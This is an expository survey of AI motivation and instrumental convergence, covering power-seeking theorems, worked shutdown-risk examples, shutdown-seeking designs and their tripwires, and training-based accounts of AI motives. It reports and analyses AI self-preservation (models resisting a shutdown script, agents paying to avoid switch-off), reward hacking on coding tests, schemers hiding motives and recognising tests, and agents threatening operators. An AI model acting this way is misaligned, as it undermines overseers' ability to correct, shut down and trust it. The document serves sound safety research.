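In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis that agents with different final goals adopt the same intermediate goals. He treats an agent's options as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the larger set, and will take at least a small risk to get it.

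Gallow had objected that such results become trivial if we define power as the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that the willingness to take risks isn't trivial, and that his results cover some of the goals on Bostrom's list. For example, survival normally gives an agent at least as many options as destruction, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing.

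In real life, one position rarely offers every option that another does. Running for president closes off a quiet private life. Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about agents' goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict their choices. His proof holds for three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other position lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table shows how well two agents can expect to do.

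| Agent | Rule one outcome out | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds three outcomes perfect (1) and one worthless (0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Finds one outcome perfect (1) and three worthless (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which position gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, until we know which kind of agent it is.

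Nearly absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty will do well whatever it wants. Most agents will therefore find such power attractive unless they already expect to do very well or pursuing it would require large sacrifices. This makes the thesis most useful for predicting what an agent will do when it has a good chance of getting far ahead of everyone else. It is much less useful when the agent has rivals of similar strength, because bids for power are then risky.

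An agent can seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. Each would accept any topping another friend suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Does a rational agent have to keep its goals?

Gallow found keeping one's goals to be the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. Being instrumentally rational means taking suitable means to the ends one has. An agent can do everything a goal requires while it still has the goal, and after giving the goal up, it can't fail to take the means to an end it no longer has. They conclude that the agent never fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has at the time.

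This argument works well for someone who loses interest in a goal. A person who gives up the piano isn't irrational for no longer practising. The argument seems less convincing when the change is a decision with foreseeable results. Suppose an agent wants as many chairs as possible to exist by Friday, and on Monday someone offers to replace this goal with a love of tables. The agent still wants chairs when it decides, and it expects 100 if it refuses and ten if it accepts, so accepting is a bad way to get what it wants.

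Southan and colleagues could reply that the agent does nothing wrong on Monday if it gives up the goal at the moment it accepts, but then something other than the goal has to explain why it accepted. A critic whom Southan quotes in a post about *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thinks that AI systems may well judge the future by their current values, because people roughly do and developers have no good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Such an agent has a reason to protect its values, whether or not rationality requires every agent to have one.

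People don't always judge the future this way. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. They may already want to be a parent in the full sense, in which case the new love serves a goal they have now. How strongly an agent guards its goals therefore depends on what else it wants, including what kind of agent it wants to be.

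### Trained goals are not random draws

The mathematical results treat goals as random draws, or give equal weight to every way of reassigning rewards, but developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Gallow sets aside the possibility that training a system for a task makes it want to do that task, and Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

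Suppose that A in the earlier example is stopping work when told to, and that developers train their systems to value this most. If the training succeeds in 90% of systems, those systems will choose A. If the other 10% end up with random goals, three quarters of them will keep their options open, which is 7.5% of all systems. The three quarters comes from the theorem, but the result depends mostly on the 10%, and only evidence about training can establish that figure. Even 7.5% would be alarming if a single powerful system could do great harm.

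If Soares is right that systems come to want things that accompanied success in training, failures of training are unlikely to be random either. Many tasks go better with more money, more time and fewer interruptions, so training could produce systems that seek these things more often than chance would. Training could also make these things final goals, just as the most successful of Singh's simulated agents came to avoid thirst for its own sake because water had helped agents like them to eat. Such a system would keep gathering resources after they had stopped being useful, much as people do.

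## One situation planned by agents with different motives

Suppose an agent has 100 units of some resource, such as money or computing time. At the start of any month it can turn units into output, one for one. Units it keeps grow by 5% a month for up to a year. But each month there is a 2% chance that someone switches the agent off, and it then loses every unit it has kept. The agents below all know this, plan equally well, and differ only in what they want.

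### Five plans

An agent that wants as much output as possible decides each month whether to spend or wait. If it waits, each unit becomes 1.05 units with a probability of 0.98, which is 1.029 units on average. Waiting is therefore better until the year ends. The agent has about a 78.5% chance (0.98¹²) of surviving the year. If it survives, it gets 100 × 1.05¹², or 179.6 units of output, so its expected output is 140.9 units.

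Suppose someone offers the agent a way to remove the risk in exchange for *x* units of its resources. The agent would then get (100 − *x*) × 1.796 units of output for certain. That is more than 140.9 as long as *x* is below about 21.5, so the agent would give up a fifth of its resources to avoid shutdown.

| What the agent wants | What it does | Expected output | Most it would pay today to remove the risk |
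|---|---|---|---|
| As much output as possible | Waits a year, then spends everything | 140.9 | 21.5 |
| 50 units of output | Spends 50 at once and has no use for the rest | 50 | Nothing |
| As much output as possible this month | Spends everything at once | 100 | Nothing |
| As much output as possible from anyone, when a successor with the same goal would inherit the funds | Waits a year, or lets the successor do so | 179.6 | Nothing |
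| To be switched off | Looks for ways to bring this about | Depends on what gets it switched off | Nothing; it would pay to increase the risk |

An observer could easily mistake one of these agents for another. An agent that wanted exactly 100 units of output would spend everything at once, like the short-sighted agent. So would the maximiser if the monthly risk were above about 4.8%, because growth would no longer make up for the risk. Offering 20 extra units today would help the observer tell the first two apart, since only the short-sighted agent has a use for them. To identify the maximiser, the observer would have to lower the risk and see whether the agent started to save.

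### When a limited target still demands a lot

The agent that wants 50 units causes little trouble because it already has twice what it needs. If it wanted 150, it would have to wait nine months for its 100 units to grow to 155, with an 83% chance of lasting that long. It would give up to about 16.5 units to remove the risk of shutdown, because the remaining 83.5 could still grow to 150 over the full year. An agent with a limited goal can therefore resist shutdown almost as strongly as a maximiser if the goal is large compared with what it has.

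Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at an acceptable level instead of the best possible result. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes that a satisficing organism's attitude to risk can switch depending on whether it has met its goal. Suppose an agent has 40 units and needs 50 by the end of the day, and any smaller amount is useless to it. It would stake all 40 on a one-in-ten chance of 50. Once it had 50, it would refuse any bet that might leave it short. An agent maximising its average number of units would turn down the one-in-ten bet, which is worth only 5 units on average.

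An agent with a small target, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, may put unlimited effort into making sure it has met that target. Suppose each unit of output has a 10% chance of being faulty and the agent wants at least 50 good ones. Making 60 gives it a 97% chance of success, and making 70 raises this to more than 99.99%. If nothing else matters to it, the agent will still turn all 100 units into output and then look for more.

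Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this "entrenchment" and trace it to three assumptions: the agent maximises expected value, never assigns any possibility zero probability, and values only reaching at least its goal. An agent that wanted an exact number would have a reason not to make extras, but it could still keep recounting. A goal with a deadline is safer because the agent can do nothing to meet it after the deadline, though an agent unsure of the date might carry on.

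An agent can also have a goal of keeping something within a range, so that it can have too much as well as too little. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) proposes a conversational agent that would keep needs such as competence, affiliation and nurturing within target bands, rather than trying to maximise nurturing forever. Like a fed animal that stops eating, the agent would then have no reason to accumulate more. But needs that recur give an agent a reason to keep running. If our agent had to keep 50 units of output available all year and replace any that broke, it would care about the risk of shutdown even though it had met its target on the first day.

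### How patience affects the price of survival

The short-sighted agent gives up nothing to remove the risk because it has already spent everything by the time the risk matters. With a longer planning horizon, it would give up more. If growth and risk continue at the same rates, and the agent counts only output it can produce within its horizon, it would give up at most 100 × (1 − 0.98ʰ) units, where *h* is the horizon in months.

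| Horizon | Most the agent would pay to remove the risk |
|---|---|
| Today only | 0 |
| 1 month | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 5.9 |
| 1 year | 21.5 |
| 5 years | 70.2 |

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, finds a similar pattern under much more general assumptions. His theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this requires a sacrifice. An earlier abstract of the paper adds that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

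Designers who choose short-sighted agents for this reason risk a different kind of harm. An agent that counts only this month's output would accept one extra unit today even if this bankrupted its operator next month. An agent maximising output over the year would refuse if it would lose its own funds in the bankruptcy. A short horizon also doesn't limit what an agent will do within that horizon. A short-sighted agent that could take another thousand units from someone this afternoon would have as much reason to do so as a patient one.

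### Who carries on the work

When the original agent is switched off, it loses its chance to act and its funds. An agent that cares about total output, whoever produces it, minds only if the output falls. A successor with the same goal and all the funds would still reach 179.6 units, so the agent has no reason to resist. If the successor could earn 6% a month instead of 5%, it would reach 201.2, and the agent should ask for a replacement immediately. But if each replacement lost half the funds, expected output would fall to 159.2, and the agent would give up as much as 11.4 units to avoid the risk.

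However, people often replace a system because they want its successor to do something different. An agent that wants output has no reason to welcome a successor that will close the project and give the money away. It would resist that replacement as strongly as the ordinary maximiser would, so it would stop tolerating replacement when its operators most need it to. It might also accept its own shutdown while secretly arranging for copies of itself to continue.

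Some evidence from language models fits this picture. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models still managed to answer later questions in 88% to 95% of cases. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that leading models stopped resisting when told that a more capable system would replace them. A successor-tolerant agent would do the same. However, the models also stopped resisting when the researchers simply explained how to comply, so they may have resisted because they were confused about their instructions, not because they cared who finished the work.

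### An agent that wants to be switched off

An agent whose only final goal is its own shutdown values the 100 units only as a means to that goal. With a 2% monthly risk of shutdown, it has a 21.5% chance of being shut down within the year. It would give up all 100 units to raise the monthly risk to 10%, because that would raise its chance for the year to about 72%.

Goldstein and Robinson propose building such agents on purpose. The operator makes shutdown hard for the agent to reach and offers it in return for useful work. In our example, the operator might promise to switch the agent off once it has produced 150 units of output. The agent would then wait nine months and spend, exactly like the agent with a final goal of 150 units. But if someone offered to remove the risk, the agent that wants output would give up 16.5 units in return, while the one that wants shutdown would refuse even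 if it had to give up nothing.

Goldstein and Robinson see three advantages in the proposal. First, shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as computing use below some threshold, and trainers could reward an agent whenever it pressed a shutdown button. Second, an agent that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded, so any entrenchment would have to happen beforehand. The third, and perhaps the greatest in their view, is that the goal can act as a tripwire. They imagine keeping the button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break its codes. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, and its operators would learn that it could hack without suffering an attack.

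The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that the agent may manipulate people into switching it off. It has little reason to work for nine months if frightening the operator would get it switched off tomorrow. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the operator can redesign the agent's surroundings after each failure, and that if the manipulation succeeds, the agent will at least be off. They also suggest a "slow shutdown", in which the operator reduces the agent's computing power until it can do almost nothing but is still running. If misbehaviour led to a year of this, the agent would be switched off sooner by doing nine months of honest work.

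This would work against minor misbehaviour, but it could fail if the agent can make a serious threat. If the agent could poison a city's water supply, its operators would want to switch it off at once, and an agent that expected this would have a reason to make the threat. Threatening people is risky for an ordinary maximiser because they may respond by switching it off, but a shutdown-seeking agent wants that response. The proposal is therefore safest when the agent can reach the button more easily than it can do serious harm.

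In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes arranging this with two nested barriers. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, with a simple shutdown button beyond it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Every dangerous ability should provide a quick way through the inner barrier. For example, the operators could set up a public website and switch the agent off as soon as anyone visits it. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access, or learned to talk people into visiting sites, could then immediately get the shutdown it wanted. Conitzer would also give the agent a secondary goal of being helpful, which it would pursue if it couldn't reach the button.

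Conitzer sets out four conditions under which this arrangement would prevent anyone from building a dangerous system:

- Any dangerous set of abilities includes a lesser set that is enough to reach the button.
- Developers test a system with roughly those lesser abilities before they build anything stronger.
- That system presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

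He admits that these assumptions are strong. The last one concerns people, who may be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier and try again until the safety valve no longer works. If the agent fails to reach the button for years, people might also come to depend on its help, and then it might work out how to leave.

The agent might also do harm before it shuts down. Conitzer worries that it could delay to prepare the perfect shutdown, create other AI systems to keep it off, or blow up the world to be rid of itself. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent that saw all its copies as itself might try to destroy them all. With this goal, identifying with its copies makes an agent more dangerous. The earlier agent, by contrast, was easier to replace because it cared about its successor's output.

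A shutdown-seeking agent might also build helpers that don't share its goal of shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make them safe, because it would share people's worry about uncontrolled machines. That seems too hopeful, because although the agent has reason to worry about helpers that might keep it running, what they do after it shuts down makes no difference to its goal.

Training could also produce a different goal from the one intended. An agent rewarded for pressing the button might come to value the pressing itself, and disconnect the button so that it could press it indefinitely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent rewarded for steps towards shutdown starts to value those steps for their own sake. It then has a reason to stay on and keep taking them, much as Singh's simulated agents would keep drinking after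 the food had gone.

### No preference about how long it runs

If agents that want to continue resist shutdown and agents that want to stop seek it, designers might aim for an agent that does neither. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simulated agents to collect coins on a grid with a button that changed how long the game lasted. The training encouraged the agents to choose at random between shorter and longer games, but to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

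In our example, leaving the risk aside, such an agent might choose between a run that ends today and produces 100 units and one that lasts all year and produces 179.6. It would choose each half the time and average 139.8 units. If the longer run produced 10,000 units, the agent would still choose it only half the time. Thorstad objects that the loss in performance can therefore be arbitrarily large. This loss is real when the agent controls how long it runs. If its operator sets the length instead, the agent loses nothing by having no preference, since it does its best in the time it has.

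Thorstad also thinks much of the debate leaves out what happens when someone asks an agent to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds, but drops them when told to. An agent that cares about people's preferences could likewise prefer to keep working until its operator asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that carrying on may cause harm. None of the five agents in our table would respond this way, because none cares about the operator's wishes for their own sake.

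### A parent with the same 100 units

Suppose a parent has the 100 units, with the same growth and a 2% monthly risk of dying and losing whatever is still invested. The child needs 30 units for food and schooling whether or not the parent survives, and anything beyond that is welcome but less important. The parent spends 30 on these needs at once and invests the other 70. If the parent survives the year, the investment grows to 125.7 units, which brings the child's total to 155.7. If the parent dies, the child has still received the first 30.

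The parent's expected total is about 128.6 units, 12.3 less than the maximiser's. The parent accepts this loss because the first 30 units matter much more than the last 30. The maximiser values every unit equally, so it would leave all 100 at risk.

The parent would probably give up more than 21.5 units to remove the risk, since most people want to live for their own sake as well as for their children's. A trustworthy guardian with enough money would be a great comfort, but the parent still wouldn't be indifferent to dying, because they also want to be there. The maximiser's plan ends after twelve months, but the parent will care what happens to the child after that.

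We therefore can't correctly predict the parent's behaviour from any one row of the table. The parent treats essentials as the agent with a fixed target would, and what is left over as the maximiser would. The parent's attitude to death matches neither. A machine could have a similar mixture of motives, but we can't infer that it does from its saving or buying protection.

### Agents with human-like motive profiles

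The plans above follow from goals that we assumed. Some researchers have built agents with simplified versions of human motives and compared the agents' choices with people's. One early test used a ring-toss game in which players choose how far from the peg to stand. In 1960, Atkinson and Litwin divided 45 people into four groups by how strongly they sought success and how strongly they tried to avoid failure, then gave each person ten throws from up to 15 feet away.

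Atkinson's theory gave the pull of a task as (*M*ₛ − *M*𝒻)(*P* − *P*²), where *P* is the chance of success, *M*ₛ the desire to succeed and *M*𝒻 the desire to avoid failing. If the first desire is stronger, the pull peaks when *P* is one half, however strong either desire is. So Merrick (2011), in *A Computational Model of Achievement Motivation for Artificial Agents*, found that agents following this formula all chose moderate distances. She replaced the formula with two S-shaped curves. The attraction of success rises with the chance of succeeding and then levels off, while the dread of failure grows as the task gets easier, because failing at something easy is the most embarrassing.

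| Motive profile | People: easy / moderate / hard | Merrick's agents: easy / moderate / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Strong desire to succeed, weak fear of failure | 11% / 82% / 7% | 14% / 76% / 10% |
| Both strong | 26% / 60% / 14% | 22% / 68% / 10% |
| Both weak | 18% / 58% / 24% | 12% / 57% / 32% |
| Weak desire to succeed, strong fear of failure | 32% / 48% / 20% | 33% / 52% / 15% |

None of the twelve differences was statistically significant. But Merrick gave each group its own ranges for four adjustable numbers, so the match shows only that the curves can reproduce these choices, and they might not predict new ones.

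Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, extended this approach to choices that involve another agent. They drew on research suggesting that people motivated by power prefer large incentives, people motivated by achievement prefer moderate ones, and people motivated by affiliation, or friendly contact, may prefer small ones. Each simulated agent has a favourite payoff size and values other payoffs less the further they are from it.

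The prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect, shows the effect. Suppose a player gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 1 for cooperating against a defector. The highest payoff is 4, so an agent with a favourite payoff of *I*\* values a payoff of *I* at 4 − |*I* − *I*\*|. The table shows the calculation for one agent of each kind.

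| Outcome for the agent | Power (*I*\* = 4) | Achievement (*I*\* = 3.25) | Affiliation (*I*\* = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It defects, the other cooperates | 4 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 1 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| Best choice | Always defect | Do what the other does | Always cooperate |

Merrick and Shafi simulated 100 pairs of learning agents, each playing thirty games from random starting tendencies. Pairs with the power profile all moved towards defecting, and pairs with the affiliation profile all moved towards cooperating. Pairs with the achievement profile moved towards one or the other, depending on their starting tendencies.

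This partly matches an experiment with people that Terhune reported in 1968. When both players had cooperated in the first game, achievement-motivated pairs cooperated with each other in 46.8% of later games, and power-motivated pairs in 9.4%. The affiliation profile is less convincing as a model of people, and Merrick and Shafi consider it less instructive. An agent with this profile most prefers to cooperate while the other player defects, but most friendly people would presumably rather have the cooperation returned. The power profile leaves the original payoffs unchanged, so in this game an agent that only seeks the highest payoff behaves just like one built to want power.

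### A household agent with seven values

In a more recent experiment, *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent called ValuePlanner several motives and no task. The agent lives alone in a simulated house with 94 objects and has seven values: bodily security, a safe environment, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship of the home, and enrichment, which means making everyday activities more meaningful. It tries to maximise the weighted sum of its gains in these values, and the weights differ between characters. Each time it repeats a similar action, it gains less.

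A language model proposes goals that suit the value weights, such as a clean table, and a second prompt is used to criticise the plan. Conventional planning software then works out the individual actions. Zhang and colleagues tested five characters, each in two starting conditions, such as rested and full or exhausted and hungry. They compared ValuePlanner with four other ways of planning with a language model, all given the same descriptions of the values. Another language model scored the results.

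| Planning method | Total value gained | Match between behaviour and assigned values | Different types of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one step at a time | 7.6 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion, learning from verbal feedback | 11.5 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve, one fixed plan | 11.8 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A, driven by desires | 11.9 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.1 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

The middle column shows that an evaluator could infer the assigned values about equally well from every system's behaviour, although ValuePlanner gained more than twice as much value as ReAct. The better planner served the same motives more effectively without making them much easier or harder to recognise.

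Changing the weights on the agent's motives or its starting condition changed what it put first. From the same neutral start, a pleasure-loving character turned to leisure and a steward to cleaning. An achiever that started out exhausted slept before pursuing its projects. As the researchers gradually moved weight from pleasure to stewardship, the agent gave up gains in pleasure for gains in stewardship. Stewardship and a safe environment rose together because tidying a room serves both.

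Zhang and colleagues also checked the language model's judgements against people's. Thirteen participants compared pairs of action sequences, and their preferences agreed closely with the model's scores. In a second study, people watched what the agent did in 16 runs and ranked its seven values clearly better than chance, without knowing the weights. This task favoured the participants because they could draw on a lifetime of watching people act for similar reasons. The researchers had adapted the values from a theory of human motivation, and the actions were familiar ones such as eating, reading and wiping a table.

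## Where the motives of current AI systems come from

ValuePlanner's designers chose its seven values and decided how much each one counted. Developers can't enter a list of motives like this into the language model underneath. In pre-training, they first train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, they adjust it to behave as a helpful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software.

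The motives of current AI systems may come from what reinforcement learning strengthens, from the characters a model learns from human writing, or from people's choices about which systems to copy and keep. All three explanations could be partly true, but they lead us to expect different behavior in situations that a system's training didn't cover.

### Motives that get themselves reinforced

According to the behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris set out in 2025, a motive persists if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. Suppose a coding system gets one point for each test its program passes. If wanting to pass tests leads it to write programs that score well, training strengthens whatever in the network produced that behaviour. In this model, a system has a motive for X if something in it favours actions it expects to lead to X, which is the predictive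 reading of a motive. X can be as small as closing every bracket in a program.

A motive's fitness depends on whether the actions it leads the system to take would raise the score. Suppose one test in ten is faulty and rejects correct programs. A system that wants its programs to work will pass nine tests, while one that wants reward will also satisfy the faulty test and pass all ten, so the motive the developers intended has lower fitness.

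Training favours some motives only while the system lacks certain abilities. A system that wants a high number in its score file will write good programs as long as it has no other way to raise the number. If it learned to edit the file without affecting the reward used in training, it could raise the number without writing good programs, and training would stop favouring that motive.

Several very different motives could earn the top score.

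| Motives | Why they score well in training | What to expect in a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking, such as wanting reward | They aim at the very thing that strengthens them | The system does what it expects to score well, even if it is harmful |
| Scheming, such as wanting paperclips in the long run | The system behaves well so that developers will deploy it with its goal intact | It looks for lasting power |
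| A mixture of narrow motives | Each covers some tasks, and together they cover all of them | It depends on which motives the situation activates |

Developers could look for reward-seekers by credibly offering high reward for a harmful action. A system that wants reward will accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. A fitness-seeker that wants to keep its influence after training will refuse to avoid attention, and a schemer has a similar reason to refuse. But a schemer also wants to take real opportunities to pursue its goal, and it may reveal itself if it mistakes a test for a real opportunity.

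A mixture of motives can include habits and rules as well as goals. Anthropic's researchers have studied a model that seeks reward by cheating on coding tasks but behaves well in conversation. Mixtures do worse on an unfamiliar task, for which the system has no narrow motive. If the system can still work out what would score well, training strengthens the more general motive that led it to do so. A mixture is more likely to persist if developers score the system in only a few ways.

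Several motives can do equally well, so the outcome also depends on which ones training tends to produce. Simplicity favours fitness-seeking and scheming, because a network may need fewer parameters for one general motive than for dozens of narrow ones. Speed favours narrow habits, which need little reasoning about consequences. The number of possible goals favours scheming, because many long-term goals would give a system a reason to get itself deployed. However, a schemer that only has to earn reward in training might gradually become a reward-seeker. The intended motives may also be more likely to arise because developers can describe them to the model.

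How much these tendencies matter depends on how long selection goes on. Suppose that wanting programs to work starts with 90% of the influence on a system's behaviour, and wanting reward starts with 10%. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies each motive's influence in proportion to its score, which is nine for wanting programs to work and ten for wanting reward. The intended motive still has 76% of the influence after ten rounds, about half after 21, and only 4% after fifty. Real training is messier, and it can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have raised their scores.

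Developers also test models before releasing them and retrain those that misbehave. This works against models that openly seek reward, but less well against those that have a reason to hide their motives. Repeatedly training a model to pass the same tests may also teach it to recognise when it is being tested.

The behavioral selection model is better at explaining why a motive might survive than at predicting which one will. It defines motives so broadly that any behaviour fits some mixture of them. To get a definite prediction, we also need to know what the AI system was like before reinforcement began.

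### A character learned from human text

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pre-training teaches a model to simulate a large cast of characters, called personas. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. The model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows to continue the story well. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

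Learning from human writing would explain how human-like motives can appear in a system that never evolved. A model's character can fear death even if the model has never faced it, because a great deal of the writing it learned from is by people who fear death.

The account also predicts that training a model on an answer to a question will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the account fits this result even though the code had no obvious connection with either wish. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues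 compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

Some AI behaviour is hard to explain unless the model is playing a human character. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed it by saying that the goal was making paperclips. Training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but stories about dangerous AI often mention it. The example also shows how easily a prompt can produce a goal, whether or not the model had it beforehand.

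Evidence from inside the networks is stronger because it bears on mechanisms. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that increased when training on narrow misbehaviour had made the model broadly harmful. The same pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. The model misbehaved more when researchers strengthened the pattern and less when they suppressed it. However, Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may detect patterns reused from pre-training more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

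Models also do things that few people would do. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out privately that it did, answered "No", and then apologised and said that it was true. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. That may be right, but an account is hard to refute if human-like behaviour counts as support for it and all other behaviour counts as a failed portrayal. The account's predictions about training are a better test, because they could easily have turned out wrong.

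The two accounts can lead to different predictions about a model that learns to cheat on coding tests. If cheating makes the Assistant a more dishonest character, the model should become less honest elsewhere too, but if training strengthens only a narrow motive, the cheating may stay in coding. Researchers have seen the first pattern in the insecure-code experiments and the second in Anthropic's model that cheated only on coding tasks. Knowing whether a new model's training presented the cheating as acceptable would therefore help predict its behaviour.

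### Is there anything behind the character?

If all of a system's motives belonged to the Assistant character, developers could concentrate on giving that character good ones. Marks and colleagues leave open whether all the motives do belong to it. At one extreme, the network might be an alien actor that has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network might run the character the way a computer's operating system runs a program, with no goals of its own.

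Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a knowledgeable character who lies about the Olympics, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever they come up. In the second case, the system would deceive its users even though none of its characters was lying.

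Marks and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows preferences outside the Assistant's own replies. They wrote a user message that offered the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the model generally favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while the version without post-training usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

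This counts against the idea that a post-trained model only predicts text. But it doesn't show that there is a second agent behind the Assistant, because the Assistant character's preferences may affect everything the model writes. The model might also have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.

Goal-directed behaviour can arise without a human character, since networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues think training will usually reuse a character that the model can already play, because this is easier than building a new agent from scratch. They think much more post-training could still change that, although they hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

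### Which systems people copy

Selection also takes place between whole AI systems, as companies release some models, drop others and copy what sells. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this will favour selfish AI. He reasons that natural selection needs only three conditions, all of which AI systems meet: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. The resemblance can come from imitation as well as reproduction.

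Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system's information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Competition also gives companies a reason to remove human checks that take time. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to deceive people, seek power and make themselves hard to switch off.

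In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Many breeds are gentle because breeders didn't let aggressive dogs reproduce. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and at present people decide which AI systems to develop and release. AI systems "domesticated" in this sense could still be dangerous, since an army could select for deadliness, as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression.

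Which motives become common among AI agents can depend heavily on who selects the agents. Suppose agents that only avoid getting caught start out as half of all agents, and in each round companies make 10% more copies of them than of other agents. After 25 rounds, they make up about 92% of the total. If inspectors also catch and withdraw a fifth of them in every round, their share falls to about 4%. Their share shrinks only if inspectors catch more than one in eleven each round.

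In reply to the worry about competition, Boudry and Friederich note that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators demanded it. They admit that AI has a much wider range of uses than a reactor and is harder to understand. Both differences make it harder for inspectors to know what to look for.

An AI system might also work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this seems to assume the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They would not count a resulting disaster as natural selection unless the selfishness had built up over many generations, though they admit the distinction would be little comfort. But on the behavioral selection model, training could produce a schemer whose final goal had nothing to do with its own survival.

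Domestication seems the better description of AI today. The two sides agree that the description would no longer fit if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources. Even under domestication, selection by customers and developers can produce traits nobody wants. If customers mostly reward agents for finishing the job and rarely see how the agents did it, they may be selecting for agents that ignore limits.

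### Do models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to discover what language models value by asking them to choose. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. The utility has an average μ and a spread σ, because a model may answer differently on different occasions. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

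P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages differ by 1 and each spread is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better and contradicted themselves less. The largest models had circular preferences, like those of the traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options. They also named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time when they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

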